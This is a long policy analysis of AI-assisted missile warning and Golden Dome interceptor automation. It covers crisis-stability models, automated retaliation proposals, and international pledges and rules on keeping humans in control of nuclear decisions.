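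The military has some evidence that people work faster with software that suggests options. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes a two-week experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025 in which people using such software produced more solutions under pressure and reached decisions faster. The article is the service's own publicity about an event it ran with industry, so it is weak evidence of how a crew would perform in a war.

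### Who turns up the automation

Gopalaswamy and Dant quote a speech of 14 September 2026 in which General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. He added that the system could rely increasingly on automation as the threat grew.

This has a sound basis in signal detection theory, because the best threshold for firing falls as real attacks become more common.

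Gopalaswamy and Dant object that Guetlein has described a slider without settling who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take alone, and what happens if an enemy learns what moves the slider. Such an enemy might stage a large exercise to push the system into automatic operation, or keep an attack small enough that the system still waits for human approval. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the rules written and rehearsed before the first interceptor enters service. They support Golden Dome, which they call "the right program", and accept that no person can approve every shot.

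Their objection becomes more serious if the warning picture itself sets the level of automation. In November 1979, a simulated attack put 1,400 missiles on the screens. A system that became automatic when it detected a mass attack would have done so on that false data and removed the officers who could reject it from the decision. The decision to increase automation therefore needs evidence from outside the fused display, such as raw sensor reports or damage from an attack. Waiting for damage would be reasonable for a defence against repeated conventional strikes, but hard to accept if the first missile might be nuclear.

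Confusion about which mode a system is in can cause accidents. This may have happened in 2003, when an officer readied Patriot launchers without intending them to fire. Golden Dome would connect far more equipment, and different parts might be in different modes.

The first tests reveal little about how the office will deal with this. In January 2026 Guetlein wanted a "glue layer" connecting existing command systems by that summer, followed by interceptors in 2027, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The wider programme's targets are a first capability in 2028 and the full design by 2035. The number of companies working on the software rose from six in January to nine by March, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals.

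Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said in August that the team had completed two live-fire exercises in eight months, according to AFCEA's *Golden Dome for America Invites Industry Partnerships* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that one took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Gibson said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, at bigger locations and ranges than any earlier test. Guetlein called the tests very promising. Officials have not published how often the software created false tracks or how much people had to approve. More tests are due over the next year if Congress provides the money.

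Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors but "has not yet bought the decision". Twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototype space-based interceptors, while no published award covers the rules for when to fire on sensor data. Their argument slightly overstates the gap, because nine companies are building the command software and some of its rules may be secret. Gopalaswamy and Dant also work in an industry that would like a contract for this work. But someone still has to choose a firing threshold before software can determine when to fire.

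That threshold would have to change if the software were used for another task. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that US forces overseas could also use the system. Patriot had this problem with the automatic mode it inherited from Safeguard, which operated far above the heights where friendly aircraft fly.

Guetlein's plan concerns interceptors. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the United States officially affirms human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the same tracks could reach the president's advisers, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in sensors and intelligence systems may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. The president could keep full control of the nuclear order and still base it on information that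 nobody had time to check.

### Why sirens are easier to automate

In Israel, a radar detection can already set off public missile-warning sirens within seconds, with no human involved in the decision. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend this as a model for Golden Dome because Israel's Home Front Command wrote the rules in advance and has practiced them during thousands of real launches.

The example is a good one for the value of preparation, but the costs of error are very different. Suppose one radar track in 100 is a missile heading for people, and failing to warn them is 10,000 times worse than sending them to a shelter for nothing. The best threshold for the siren is a likelihood ratio of about

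99 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.01,

so it should sound even when the evidence points fairly strongly away from a missile. Now suppose that in peacetime one rocket in a million is part of an attack, and that letting it through is 1,000 times worse than shooting down a peaceful one. The interceptor's threshold is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000.

On these invented but plausible figures, firing an interceptor requires evidence 100,000 times stronger than sounding a siren does. People can leave the shelter a few minutes after a false siren, but nobody can restore a rocket that an interceptor has destroyed.

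People who repeatedly go to shelters for false alarms may stop going, as the experiments on false alarms would predict, so the threshold for sounding sirens can't be as low as a calculation for a single night would suggest. Israel can adjust its threshold from long experience of real attacks, but Golden Dome's designers have no real ICBM attacks to learn from.

Some decisions do not need to be made faster. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them, but nobody could establish their purpose or had the authority to act. A rule about who could act would have helped where a two-second display would not.

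### China and Russia

The best public evidence on China comes from its military's requests for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024 to see what it wanted from AI in command, surveillance and targeting. These requests are at the same stage as DIU's call, so they can't establish that AI already sorts data from China's warning satellites.

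Even less is public about AI in Russia's warning system. The system's known difficulty is a shortage of working Tundra satellites. Software can make better use of those satellites' data, but it can't use that data to identify a launch that none of them was in position to detect.

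## Whether automated warning makes nuclear war more likely in a crisis

In a crisis, a country depends on its rival's warning system as well as its own, because a false alarm in either could start a war. The economist Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears losing its forces if it waits.

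### How the fear feeds on itself

Suppose a country would suffer damage F if it struck first and its rival retaliated with whatever survived, and damage S if the rival struck first. If neither strikes, it suffers nothing. Striking first does less expected damage than waiting when

p × S > F, or p > F/S,

where p is the chance that the rival will otherwise strike. If the rival's forces are well protected, a first strike destroys few of them and the retaliation is terrible. With F at 95 and S at 100, a leader would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If the rival's missiles are easy to destroy, F might be only 30, and a 31% chance of attack would be enough.

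The rival's leaders can do the same sum. Let each side's chance of striking be a base chance a, from accident or aggression, plus k times the chance that it expects the other to strike. If both sides judge each other correctly, p = a + kp, so

p = a / (1 − k).

With a base chance of 1%, p is 2% when k is 0.5 and 10% when k is 0.9. Once k reaches 1, the fear has no stable level and grows until one side strikes.

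A short decision window raises both a and k. Crews with less time mistake more harmless events for attacks, which raises a. Leaders who can't wait for confirmation have to rely more on what they expect the other side to do, which raises k. Vulnerable missiles also raise k, because a state that waits to launch may lose them.

The model is crude, and k has probably been low for most of the nuclear age, since no known false alarm has led to a launch, even when American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980. But most of those alarms came outside a serious crisis. A leader who launches in response to a false warning strikes first without meaning to.

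### What better fusion could do for both sides

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, because it can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more of the data. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, add that fewer missed detections would also help, because an attacker who expects the other side to see the missiles coming has less to gain from surprise.

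Software that helped officers find the cause of an alarm could save them a lot of time. Barrett and colleagues assumed that alarms take three and a half minutes on average to resolve, which leaves 14% unresolved after seven minutes. If better software halved the average, fewer than 2% would remain unresolved after seven minutes. Faster displays alone would not achieve this, because officers would also need to see at once which sensors had reported an object, which had not, and whether anyone had announced a launch.

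Good warning can also show that no attack is under way. In 1995 Russia's satellites detected no mass launch from the American missile fields, which helped Russian leaders interpret a single unidentified rocket. The United States therefore benefits if Russian satellites work well, even though they watch American missiles.

These benefits depend on leaders using the time to wait. Soviet planners first rejected launch on warning because their sensors were too poor, and the idea became more plausible as the sensors improved. AI could make it more plausible still. If software made convincing false alarms five times rarer, but leaders became ten times more likely to launch on one, the risk of a mistaken launch would double.

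### Errors that crews can't question

Messmer worries most that a neural network may be wrong when its operators have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. The lack of data from real nuclear crises makes such errors more likely.

Programs other than neural networks can also mislead their users. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators chose data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased output contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. VRYAN is a useful precedent because its fault lay in the choice of data, which a more accurate sensor would not have corrected.

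Modern systems would have many more sources to draw on. The Arms Control Association counts more than 100 nuclear command systems in the US Air Force alone, and many networks built for other purposes feed into them or could. Even after testing one program thoroughly, engineers may not know what happens when its output becomes another program's input.

### Alerts that set off other alerts

A government that receives an ambiguous warning may raise its readiness before it knows what the warning means. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argues that such precautions can add to the crisis. Extra surveillance can look like a search for targets, and a deployment meant to keep options open can look like preparation for war.

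Automated warning could make a crisis more dangerous by counting a rival's reaction to U.S. moves as fresh evidence of an attack. Suppose a rival disperses its mobile missiles before 90% of attacks but in only 5% of ordinary weeks. Seeing them disperse then multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. But if the United States has just sent its bombers into the air, the rival might disperse its missiles as a precaution 60% of the time, even when it plans no attack. The same observation should then multiply the odds by only 1.5. A program without data on the bombers would still use 18 and might recommend another alert, which could cause a similar error in the rival's software.

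Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The comparison is limited because the trading programs could act alone, while people have so far had to order nuclear alerts. But people following their procedures can also spread an alert. On 3 June 1980, an officer called a conference to end a false alarm, and the conference caused Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.

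An attack on the warning computers would be still harder to interpret. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warn an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider and colleagues in which some teams could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack. These rates are probably too high for real leaders, because war games have no real consequences, but they suggest that finding such a weakness can tempt a side to attack.

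### More warning without more understanding

Software can detect and classify a movement within seconds, but Phua notes that leaders still have to work out what the other side intends, consult allies and consider how their own response will look. Faster detection helps them do this only if they get the minutes it saves. If each side uses those minutes to act sooner, leaders on both sides have no more time to think than before.

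Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with a "firehose of information". Software could summarise the information to reduce the flow, but a president with seven minutes could not check whether the summary had left out the one sensor report that contradicted the rest.

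This kind of danger can arise without a rogue machine. Biddle (2026) makes that point in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* about the false report on a Chinese ship, which a chatbot produced under direct human supervision.

More time also lets officials discard bad ideas. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, notes in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that US officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis and later dropped them. Singer also says that a hypersonic glider cuts the decision window from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. That is roughly right for radar warning of a long-range glider, but not for satellite warning.

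### The fear that AI will find hidden missiles

Most arguments about AI and nuclear warning concern the side that receives the warning. AI could also help an attacker find a country's hidden missiles, which would make that country less confident that it can safely wait before launching them. The World Economic Forum (2018) published an early version of this concern, quoting Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, as saying that "autonomous systems don't need to kill people to undermine stability". Surveillance that seemed complete might convince a country that it could lose its whole force in one strike.

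Before AI became prominent, Chinese experts quoted by the Jamestown Foundation already worried that the United States could find and destroy Chinese nuclear missiles with precise conventional weapons. In November 2026 the New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, civilian and military. The review's main finding, as summarised in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), is that Chinese researchers warn that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike the missiles faster.

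The figure from the review that has attracted the most attention is a projection by two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that AI and other technologies could shorten the American decision process "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". It describes how quickly the United States might decide, not a missile's flight time or the warning China would receive. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026) presents it more broadly, as the time left for decisions in a nuclear crisis, and adds that it forces China's leaders to choose between launching on warning and risking their whole arsenal. The other accounts of the review don't report that choice.

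A faster American decision could still matter to China because its mobile missile launchers would have less time to move. If the United States located a launcher, took 15 minutes to decide and fired a submarine missile that arrived 15 minutes later, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. With a decision in 90 seconds, the area would shrink to about 380 square kilometres. That is still a large area to destroy, so the attacker would also need to track the launcher while the missile was in flight.

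There is little evidence that AI can locate mobile or hidden missiles. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, notes that Buckley's review reports fears and projections, contains no official Chinese statement, and does not show that AI has this ability. CSET found that Chinese experts had overestimated American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections, and compared their fears to the Cold War belief in a "missile gap". According to Singer, American drones hunted for hidden Iranian missiles in 2026 and destroyed some. But those drones could loiter nearby, which would be far harder over China's interior.

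An attacker would also have to find nearly all of a country's weapons. If it has an independent chance q of destroying each of n weapons, its chance of destroying them all is qⁿ. At q = 95%, it would have an 8% chance of destroying all of 50 mobile missiles and a 90% chance of destroying both of two submarines at sea. A country with few submarines is therefore more vulnerable to a breakthrough in finding them, while one with many launchers is more vulnerable to a shared weakness, such as a hacked network that reveals every launcher's position at once.

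China is already spreading its forces out. Stanciuc reports that it has about 620 warheads and about 320 silos in its northern deserts, is forecast to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 warheads deployed. Noude, citing the Times, adds that fear of American AI could make Beijing less willing to limit its arsenal.

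### How Russia and China read Golden Dome

A missile defence that could not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack might still stop retaliation by the few missiles that survive a first strike. Suppose a first strike leaves China with ten warheads that can reach the United States, and the defence has an 80% chance of stopping each one. On average two would get through, and there would be an 11% chance that none did. Against 100 warheads, the same defence would let through about 20. Chinese planners may therefore see AI that finds their missiles and a defence that intercepts the survivors as a combined threat.

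In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing". The American plan has since become clearer, and its first stage is more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Guetlein said in September 2026 that the stage due by 2028 would focus on attacks by rogue states and on "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders.

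Protection against decapitation could help calm a crisis, because a president who expects to survive a small attack has less reason to launch before it lands. Rivals are unlikely to find this reassuring, since President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against all missile attacks, including those of equal powers. The Pentagon has also refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office, which put the cost of the full system at $1.2 trillion, compared with Guetlein's estimate of $185 billion. If Congress's analysts can't learn what the system will do, foreign planners will probably assume that it is highly capable.

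### Machines that would retaliate

A government that fears it will have no time to respond can decide in advance and leave a machine to carry out the decision. The Soviet Union came close to this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked once somebody had switched it on:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
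2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it passed authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

The Soviet Perimeter system was only semi-automatic, because a person still had to act at the end. It also required the detection of explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than missiles on a screen. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, later said that it was partly meant to restrain hasty leaders. If they believed that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

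In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American counterpart to the Soviet system of that name. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave the president too little time to respond to an attack. The United States might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". It would detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the nuclear forces, using responses chosen beforehand.

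The proposal addresses a real problem, since by Blair's step times the deadline in a submarine attack passes before the president's briefing ends. But a system that acts on warning is vulnerable to every fault in that warning. If one had been connected to the screen at Strategic Air Command on 3 June 1980, it would have received a false report of 2,020 Soviet ICBMs. Designers could have the system check the raw sensor data, which would have exposed that fault, but they could not be sure they had anticipated the next one, and nobody would be there to telephone a radar site. A system that waited for explosions, like Perimeter, would address the fear of decapitation with much less risk of error.

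Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before adding AI. Even scholars optimistic about AI in nuclear forces reject automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Cox and Williams, who see many uses for AI in deterrence but write, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making".

Singer thinks the debate is irrelevant because no leader would surrender the most important decision of their life to a machine. Voters would punish a president who proposed it, and authoritarian rulers like to keep such power for themselves. This is persuasive about a permanent handover in peacetime, but a leader who expects to be killed in a decapitation strike may prefer some arrangement for launching without them to none. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military officers in various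 circumstances. Singer also argues that nuclear forces have little use for AI because they aim at large, fixed targets, though China's mobile missiles are an obvious exception.

### Whether automated threats are more credible

A government might also automate its nuclear forces to win a crisis. Schelling compared nuclear brinkmanship to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer that launches automatically might make the threat more believable, because fear of the consequences would not stop it from launching.

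Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, and on 117 members of the British parliament. They asked participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. In the first version, the warning was vague. In the second, Putin threatened at least one nuclear strike on Britain or another European country, and would make the final decision himself. In the third, an AI system would launch the nuclear strike automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft.

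In the first public sample, people put the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. They were also more reluctant to cross Putin's line, with 20% strongly opposed compared with 11%. The second experiment used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The difference in credibility remained, but the difference in reluctance was no longer statistically significant.

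Members of parliament responded differently.

| Members' answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed how likely the members thought a strike was, but support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates because nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought it would be easier to explain backing down to voters.

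The experiments probably make automation look more effective than it would be, because participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. Real governments would have to guess, and an opponent could be bluffing. The threat also depended on a warning system that could mistake a flock of birds for a strike aircraft and start a nuclear war even though NATO had not crossed the line. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results suggest some governments may be tempted to adopt such systems, not that they should.

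### Removing the deadline

A country can avoid much of this danger if it doesn't need to launch before the warheads land, usually because it has missile submarines at sea. If the submarines survive, a country that ignores a real warning loses its silo missiles but can still retaliate. In the threshold formula from signal detection theory, reducing the harm from a missed attack by nine tenths raises the strength of evidence needed to launch tenfold. Leaders can then wait for explosions, which would show whether the attack was real more reliably than any fused display.

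William Perry, a former US defense secretary, wanted to go further and retire the American silo missiles, because their vulnerability creates the deadline.

Defenders of launch under attack reply that an enemy planning to destroy the silos can't be sure the missiles will still be in them, so the option may deter an attack even if no president would use it. An enemy would also have to aim hundreds of warheads at the silos. If the United States relied on submarines alone, a breakthrough in finding them could undo its whole deterrent. And submarines can retaliate only if someone survives to give the order and can still reach them.

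The last objection is a good reason to protect leaders and communications, which would help under any launch policy. The argument from deterrence leaves out a risk. For an enemy to believe that the president might launch on warning, the United States has to keep the missiles, crews and procedures ready to do it, and they would be equally ready during a false alarm. Keeping silo missiles without planning to launch them on warning would preserve most of their value as targets while avoiding the risk of launching them on a false alarm.

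American policy falls between these positions. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans but to keep the ability to do it. Russia's published doctrine allows its leaders to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data on a missile launch, before anything explodes. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise is hard to reconcile with the "early warning counterstrike" that the US Defense Department expects China to adopt, because a launch on a false warning would be first use even if China's leaders believed they were under attack.

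China's new silos increase the temptation to launch on warning. Unlike mobile launchers, silos can't move, so their missiles must either survive a strike or be launched before it arrives. Schelling argued that each side should want the other's retaliatory forces to be safe, because an enemy that can wait is less dangerous. By that reasoning, American success in tracking China's mobile missiles would carry a risk, because it would push Beijing to rely more on a warning system that is new and little understood abroad.

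## Rules that reserve decisions for people

Governments could limit these dangers by agreeing on which decisions machines may not make. Since 2022, several have promised that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these promises are political commitments that no court can enforce. Most are clearer about the order to launch than about the warning before it.

### What governments have promised

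In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has stood by this wording. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations for all three countries, calls it a "long-standing commitment".

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a narrower promise to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Either country could keep that promise even if software handled every step of the warning.

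The US defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision, but it does not mention missile warning.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and explain how they would carry them out. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is only a recommendation.

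The main American rule for interceptors is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve each shot.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Nuclear launch | Missile warning | Interception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Three governments, politically | Yes | Yes, through the word "informing" | No |
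| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Two governments, politically | Yes | No | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | US government, as a statement of policy | Yes | Not named | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nobody, legally | Yes | Yes, if warning counts as part of command and control | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The Pentagon | Not singled out | Only inside a weapon system | Yes |

### Whether the rules reach the warning

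The Biden–Xi statement and the American statute arguably reserve only the final decision for people and do not cover the fused warning. The three-country pledge and the UN resolution also cover the warning, at least on paper, but neither explains what human control of a warning would require.

Read literally, the three-country pledge of 2022 seems to forbid software that deletes doubtful tracks before an officer sees them. If the software deleted a real missile's track, no person would have taken part in an action critical to informing the president. But computers were turning satellite data into launch reports decades before the pledge, and the three governments surely did not mean to abolish that. A person therefore has to be involved somewhere between the sensor and the president, but the governments have not said where. An officer who confirmed a fused track without seeing any sensor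 reports might be enough to satisfy the pledge.

The UN resolution also leaves unclear whether it covers warning sensors. American officials usually count these sensors as part of nuclear command, control and communications, but the General Assembly did not define the term. It expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows" and singled out the decision to launch as one of the most sensitive stages.

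An older, legally binding agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is more specific about warning. Signed in 1971, it requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or there are signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date, and China is not a party. It gives officials a reason to contact the other government while an alarm is still unexplained, but it doesn't regulate how either side reaches its assessment.

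### Rules for interceptors

Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts human-supervised systems that defend a manned base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for crews to handle one by one. A Patriot battery running in automatic mode to protect a base from ballistic missiles fits that description well.

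Golden Dome's space-based interceptors probably do not qualify for the local defence exemption, because hitting a rocket over another country's territory is hard to describe as local defence. An automatic version would therefore need senior review. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that requires it.

The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A fusion program that only sends tracks to a command post could therefore be exempt from a rule that would apply if it aimed an interceptor, even though its errors could be just as deadly in either role.

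Binding international rules still seem distant. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement's text, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

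### Why states voted no or abstained

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of those nine have nuclear weapons. China and India abstained, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

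The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. Their objection had some merit, because the only benefits the text mentions concern disarmament, such as checking that states have destroyed their weapons. It doesn't mention that better software might help a crew recognise a false alarm.

Even so, the three governments' own pledge already covers roughly what the resolution demands. The resolution would add pressure to publish policies and explain how they work in practice. That would be the biggest change for the three governments, though they did not give it as a reason for voting no.

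India explained its position more fully in the committee that first considered the text, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate affirmed that humans would make any decision to use Indian nuclear weapons. But India thought states lacked a common understanding of the concepts involved, that AI could improve nuclear command systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Japan also abstained, saying the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities.

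India's complaint about concepts is the strongest of these objections, because two governments could both promise "human control" and build very different systems. Switzerland voted yes but made a related criticism. Its delegate said the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons and did not describe the follow-up in enough detail.

The paragraph on AI's technical limits had less support than the resolution as a whole. It warns that malfunctions, intrusion and bias could produce misleading outputs with catastrophic results, so it is the paragraph most relevant to warning systems that use sensor fusion. The Assembly vote on it was 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote* (2025). Switzerland abstained on the paragraph in committee because it seemed to mix general computer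 risks with risks specific to AI.

Mexico had already softened the draft to win more votes. Egypt, which voted yes, regretted how much the draft had been weakened and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". More concessions might not have changed those states' votes.

The United States has also become warier of UN rules on military AI more broadly. In 2025 it voted against a general resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the U.S. delegation's warning about "centralized control over a critical technology". The nuclear resolution was far more divisive than the general one, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

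### What governments agreed or proposed in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

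Bessent's fuller remarks contain two standards. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first standard could cover every use of an interceptor. The second probably excludes a battery shooting down one incoming missile, but destroying another country's rocket from orbit would likely count as major.

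Neither standard clearly covers missile warning. A program that labels a bright spot as a missile is classifying it, and most people would not call that a military decision, even if one follows within minutes. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each state voted on a published text, but the Shenzhen understanding rests on one official's account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

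Ten days after Bessent spoke, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. The proposal covers AI in general. If governments applied it to their armed forces, disclosure would be the most useful part for missile warning, because crews in one country could learn from false alarms in another.

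At a UN conference on 4 December, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. At a forum held just before it, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast AI could leave less time for deliberation, but accepted that it might also identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

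### How to tell whether a person had a real choice

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether its officers are free to reject a warning. A console that waits for approval may act automatically after a change of setting or a software update. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to let rivals inspect their warning software, because an inspection would also show the rivals how to fool it.

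Even complete access to a system's records might not show whether an officer checks its warnings or approves them all automatically. Suppose the warnings are right 99% of the time and an officer has approved all of the last 100. In about 37% of runs of 100 warnings, every warning would be right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so a perfectly careful officer would have the same record as one who approves everything.

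Drills with deliberate errors would quickly distinguish officers who check the system's tracks from those who approve everything. If trainers slipped 20 false tracks into a simulator, an officer who approved everything would catch none, while one who caught 70% would reject about 14. Trainers would also have to include simulated attacks, or an officer could score well by rejecting everything. They would have to limit the crew to the time and information available in a real alarm.

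A country's own auditors could run these drills and report the results to its legislature. Foreign governments would have to take published results largely on trust, but they could still learn something from the procedures if governments disclosed them, as Hayes proposes.

### Rules aimed at the warning stage

A rule to protect the judgment of warning crews would need to be more specific than "human control". It could require that sensor reports reach each command post by a route that bypasses the fusion program, and that any track the program deletes remain available for review. Engineers could implement these requirements and auditors could check them. Complying would mean adding communication lines and giving crews more to look at.

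The United States already requires missile warnings to come from two kinds of sensor, but this is a national rule that a president can override. Now that software fuses the data, the rule should count two sensor reports as independent only if they reach the officer separately. Other nuclear-armed states could declare a similar requirement without revealing what their sensors can detect, though a state with no warning satellites couldn't meet it.

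Launch notification has the longest record. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to specify the launch and impact areas. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The voluntary 2002 Hague Code of Conduct also covers rockets that carry satellites, but China has not joined it.

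These arrangements would not help if the notice never reached the radar crew, as apparently happened in 1995. Governments could agree on a standard digital format so that notices go straight to crews' screens. The software should not silence an alarm just because it matches a notice, since an attacker could announce a research flight and launch a missile instead.

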